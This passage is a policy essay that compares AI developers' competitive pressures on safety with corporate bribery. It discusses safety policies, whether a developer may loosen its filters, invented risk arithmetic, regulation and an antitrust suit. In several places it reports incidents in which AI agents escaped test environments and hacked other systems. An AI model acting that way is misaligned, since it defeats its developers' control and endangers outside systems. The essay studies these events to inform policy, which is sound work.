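A strict rule that a company sets for itself can also distort its measurements. As GovAI explains, Anthropic's old policy required very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, at the higher capability thresholds, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached them. Managers at Siemens similarly reacted to compulsory rules on consultants by calling their consultants "agents". Anthropic's new policy reduces the temptation to avoid declaring a threshold reached by making the consequences less burdensome, but much of that change comes from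 requiring less.

### Staying in the race for the public's sake

Bribers sometimes argued that the public gained when the better company won. Safety-minded AI developers such as Anthropic similarly argue that it benefits the public for them to stay among the leading developers, where they can keep doing safety research.

The level-playing-field argument is stronger for AI developers in one respect. Anyone, including competitors, can use a developer's published research on how to stop a model from deceiving its users, whereas Lockheed kept the profit from its bribes. A leading developer may also have more influence over laws that bind everyone.

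It is less clear that Anthropic uses that influence well. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would have examined developers, but the draft would have let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and the court would have had to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

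The draft had good provisions on security and automated AI research, as Hashim acknowledges. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The following month, Amodei called for a mandatory waiting period that would slow Anthropic too. I would not conclude from one draft that the company's public purpose is a pretence, but the draft weakens the argument that its commercial success will reliably produce better rules.

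In the hospital example, a good test of a company's sincerity was whether it supported enforcement that would lose it contracts. The equivalent test for an AI developer is whether it supports a rule that the government could enforce against the developer's own best model. GovAI argues that if no company can safely act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

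### Green's conditions applied to a weakened safeguard

Ronald Green's five conditions for joining in a bad practice lead to different conclusions for different safeguards. Suppose a developer's model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Its filters block such requests, but they also annoy legitimate biologists. A competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker filters and is taking some of the developer's customers. May the developer loosen its filters?

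**Unavoidable harm to the company.** The developer would probably fail this condition. It will lose some sales, but it can avoid part of the loss without loosening the filters for everybody. It could check biologists' identities and give them wider access, as Anthropic's policy allows for some trusted users. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, Green requires an impartial look at such alternatives.

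**Direct harm to others.** How much harm a developer adds by weakening its filters to match a competitor's depends on how people get the competitor's model. If anyone can download and keep that model, an attacker may gain almost nothing from a second source. If the competitor runs the model on its own computers, it can later improve its filters or close the attacker's account, and the attacker could then use the developer's model instead.

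**Encouraging others.** The public rule here might be "a developer may weaken a safeguard if a competitor's is weaker". If developers are ranked by safety without ties, every developer except the last has a competitor with weaker safeguards, so nearly all of them could use the rule at once. OpenAI also requires that overall risk not rise meaningfully, which makes its own rule much narrower if it reads that requirement strictly.

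Refusing to weaken safety filters is more likely to discourage others than refusing to bribe was in the hospital tender, because rival developers can strengthen their filters at any time, while the rival bidders could not take back their bribes. A company that keeps good filters and stays in business also shows regulators that good filters are affordable.

The condition that refusing would cause greater harm does little to justify loosening the filters, because losing some biologists to a competitor will not hand control of AI to a reckless company. The condition matters more for a long pause, which could make a developer fall behind the leading companies. Green's warning about getting the facts wrong applies there, and Anthropic itself says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

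If these answers are right, the developer could drop a filter that had become useless because the same help was permanently and freely available elsewhere, but it could not loosen its filters merely because a competitor's were worse.

In another passage that Green cites, Hobbes held that people must obey the laws of nature once they have "sufficient security" that others will do the same. Anthropic similarly promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. But Hobbes excused people from obeying alone when it meant "certain ruin", whereas Anthropic's promise doesn't apply whenever that evidence is missing, even if restraint would do the company little harm.

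### Four developers and one catastrophe

Refusing to bribe may leave an official just as corrupt, because someone else pays him. Restraint by an AI developer can lower the total risk even if nobody follows. Suppose four developers each add a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chances are independent. The figures are invented. The total is

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄),

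where p₁ to p₄ are the four developers' chances. With all four at 1 percent, the total is about 3.9 percent. The table shows what happens if one developer cuts its own share to 0.2 percent.

| Response of the other three | Total risk |
|---|---|
| They stay at 1% | 3.2% |
| One of them also cuts to 0.2% | 2.4% |
| All of them also cut to 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Each rises to about 1.27% | 3.9% |
| Each rises to 1.5% | 4.6% |

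If the others do not react, the careful developer reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The gain disappears if its restraint raises the risk from each of the other three by about 0.27 points. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, or if those companies hurried because they saw a chance to take the lead.

The same numbers help test the claim that a careful developer should stay in the race. If the developer at 0.2 percent left and the others remained at 1 percent, the total risk would fall from 3.2 to about 3.0 percent. To offset the risk it adds by staying, the developer would have to bring each of the other three down to about 0.93 percent. Shared safety research could plausibly achieve that small reduction. But if the developer's presence made the others race harder, staying would increase the total risk.

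The formula assumes that each developer could cause a separate catastrophe, for example by losing control of its own model. Misuse can work differently, because a terrorist who needs help with a weapon may try one model after another until one helps. If three models will help him, safeguarding the fourth against misuse achieves little, just as one honest bidder achieves little when three others have bribed the minister.

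The claim that one developer's restraint changes nothing is most persuasive when other models already provide the same help, and least persuasive when the danger is that the developer's own AI escapes. OpenAI's competitor clause covers both misuse and AI that speeds up AI research, so OpenAI would need to assess these dangers separately when deciding whether a weaker safeguard raised the overall risk.

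### How rivals respond

Bribery in Vietnam rose among companies not covered by the OECD Convention, which gives some reason for pessimism. If AI developers reacted the same way, one company's restraint could produce no overall gain in safety. But the rise may have come from officials making up for lost bribes, and AI has no obvious counterpart to those officials, since investors and customers may want faster progress but do not collect a payment each time a company drops a safeguard.

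In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model of two bidders, the other bidder's response depends on whether the company that holds back was ahead. By analogy, a leading AI developer that slowed down might tempt its competitors to hurry, while one that was level with a single competitor might allow that competitor to relax. I would not put much weight on this, because the model has only two firms and cannot describe several developers that keep racing each other after one drops back. An AI company can also hurry without becoming less safe.

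The events of 2026 offer more direct evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of one kind were still on hold in mid-August. In September, after another agent escaped, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The heads of rival companies did not publicly celebrate the chance to get ahead, and several endorsed a slower pace that month. Anthropic delayed its own training in November.

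This is more consistent with restraint spreading than with restraint provoking a rush. But all these companies had seen the same alarming incidents and may have been responding to those. Public statements also don't show whether a company quietly cut safety work to catch up.

Many people inside the companies doubt that one company can slow down alone. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios. The signatories ask Washington to support an international system that could slow development, and say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. These people know the industry well, but executives at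 Siemens also sincerely believed that they could not stop paying bribes alone, and that belief helped them continue.

A developer can decide what to do without being certain how its rivals will respond. Suppose, in the example above, that its restraint will either persuade one competitor to follow, bringing the total risk to 2.4 percent, or lead all three competitors to raise their risk to 1.5 percent each, bringing the total to 4.6 percent. Restraint then lowers the expected risk if the chance that a competitor follows is above about 30 percent. Two people who agreed about what the developer owed the public would still give it opposite advice if one put that chance at 20 percent and the other at 50 percent.

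Governments face a similar choice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling AI oversight so that its companies can win. President Trump's 2025 order on bribery rested on similar reasoning, but European governments did not follow it. *AI regulation*, a theoretical paper on competition between regulators, warns that companies may share their gains with places that offer weak rules. Governments that let exporters claim bribes as tax deductions went further by sharing the cost of the bribes.

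### Laws that would bind every developer

The European Union has the broadest powers already in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers apply to American developers that sell in Europe, much as the FCPA applies to European companies with shares listed in New York.

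The Commission has yet to show how strictly it will use them. On December 4, Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law does not cover some of the dangers that are hardest for competitors and the public to check.

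Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
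| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards for internal and external use |

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. This liability would raise the expected cost of weak safeguards, as the penalty P raises the expected cost of bribery in the two-bidder example.

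The bills have better prospects than they would have had a year ago. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. But Senate Democrats are still short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Trump rejected calls for regulation in September.

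His administration already reviews advanced models before release, under a framework that it has not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers. This secrecy is probably costly, since companies seem to have lost business because the FCPA's rule on agents was unclear, even though that rule was published. Secrecy also keeps developers from knowing whether their competitors must follow the same rules.

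### Proposed limits and the antitrust suit

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement among developers on November 30. Constantin reports that companies would accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

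They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The proposal therefore resembles an integrity pact without a monitor. It might hold among developers that would prefer to be careful if their rivals were too, but an agreement also needs a way to deal with a developer that would not be careful even then.

American competition law presents another difficulty. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic and the other three companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down and so giving subscribers less for their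 money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Public praise for a rival's essay seems to me weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some of those talks, while Altman said the work did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

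Companies that jointly refuse to pay bribes also worry about accusations of collusion, but their position is easier to defend because a pact against bribery normally gives buyers a better deal, while a pact to slow AI delays a product that people are paying for. Under the plaintiffs' position, the only options left would be unilateral restraint and legislation. The companies say unilateral restraint is too costly to rely on, and if they are right, legislation is more urgent.

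### The twenty years before the OECD Convention

After banning foreign bribery, the United States took twenty years to get a treaty against it. AI developers began asking for common rules much sooner. In June 2026, less than three years after publishing the first safety framework, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. OpenAI joined its call for an international body that month, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

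Griffith and Lee argue that American exporters wanted a treaty only because they could not get rid of their own ban. AI companies' motives may differ. They have asked for international rules while facing much less regulation at home, which suggests that at least some of their fear is sincere. They may also want a federal law they helped write instead of several strict state laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft gives some support to that suspicion.

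An AI agreement would have to change the behaviour of far fewer companies than a bribery treaty, which has to reach thousands of exporters and their agents. Only a small number of developers build the most capable models. Negotiators could also copy the OECD Convention's solution to the problem of going first, by having an AI agreement take effect only once enough of the leading developers, or the countries where they work, have joined.

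A common rule might even make safety cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect them against the strongest likely attackers who are outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as such threats. In a roughly similar way, a bribery ban that binds every bidder can reduce the bribes they all pay.

But countries do not always enforce a common rule after passing it, as the OECD Convention's uneven record shows. China's absence would also matter more for AI than it does for bribery, because Chinese developers are closing the gap with models that anyone can download. One such model can make a safeguard against misuse useless everywhere, a much wider effect than losing a contract to a company outside a bribery treaty.

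There is also much less time to set rules for AI than there was for bribery. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. Eighteen months is very short compared with the history of bribery law, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2026 that AI might be fully able to improve itself by 2027.
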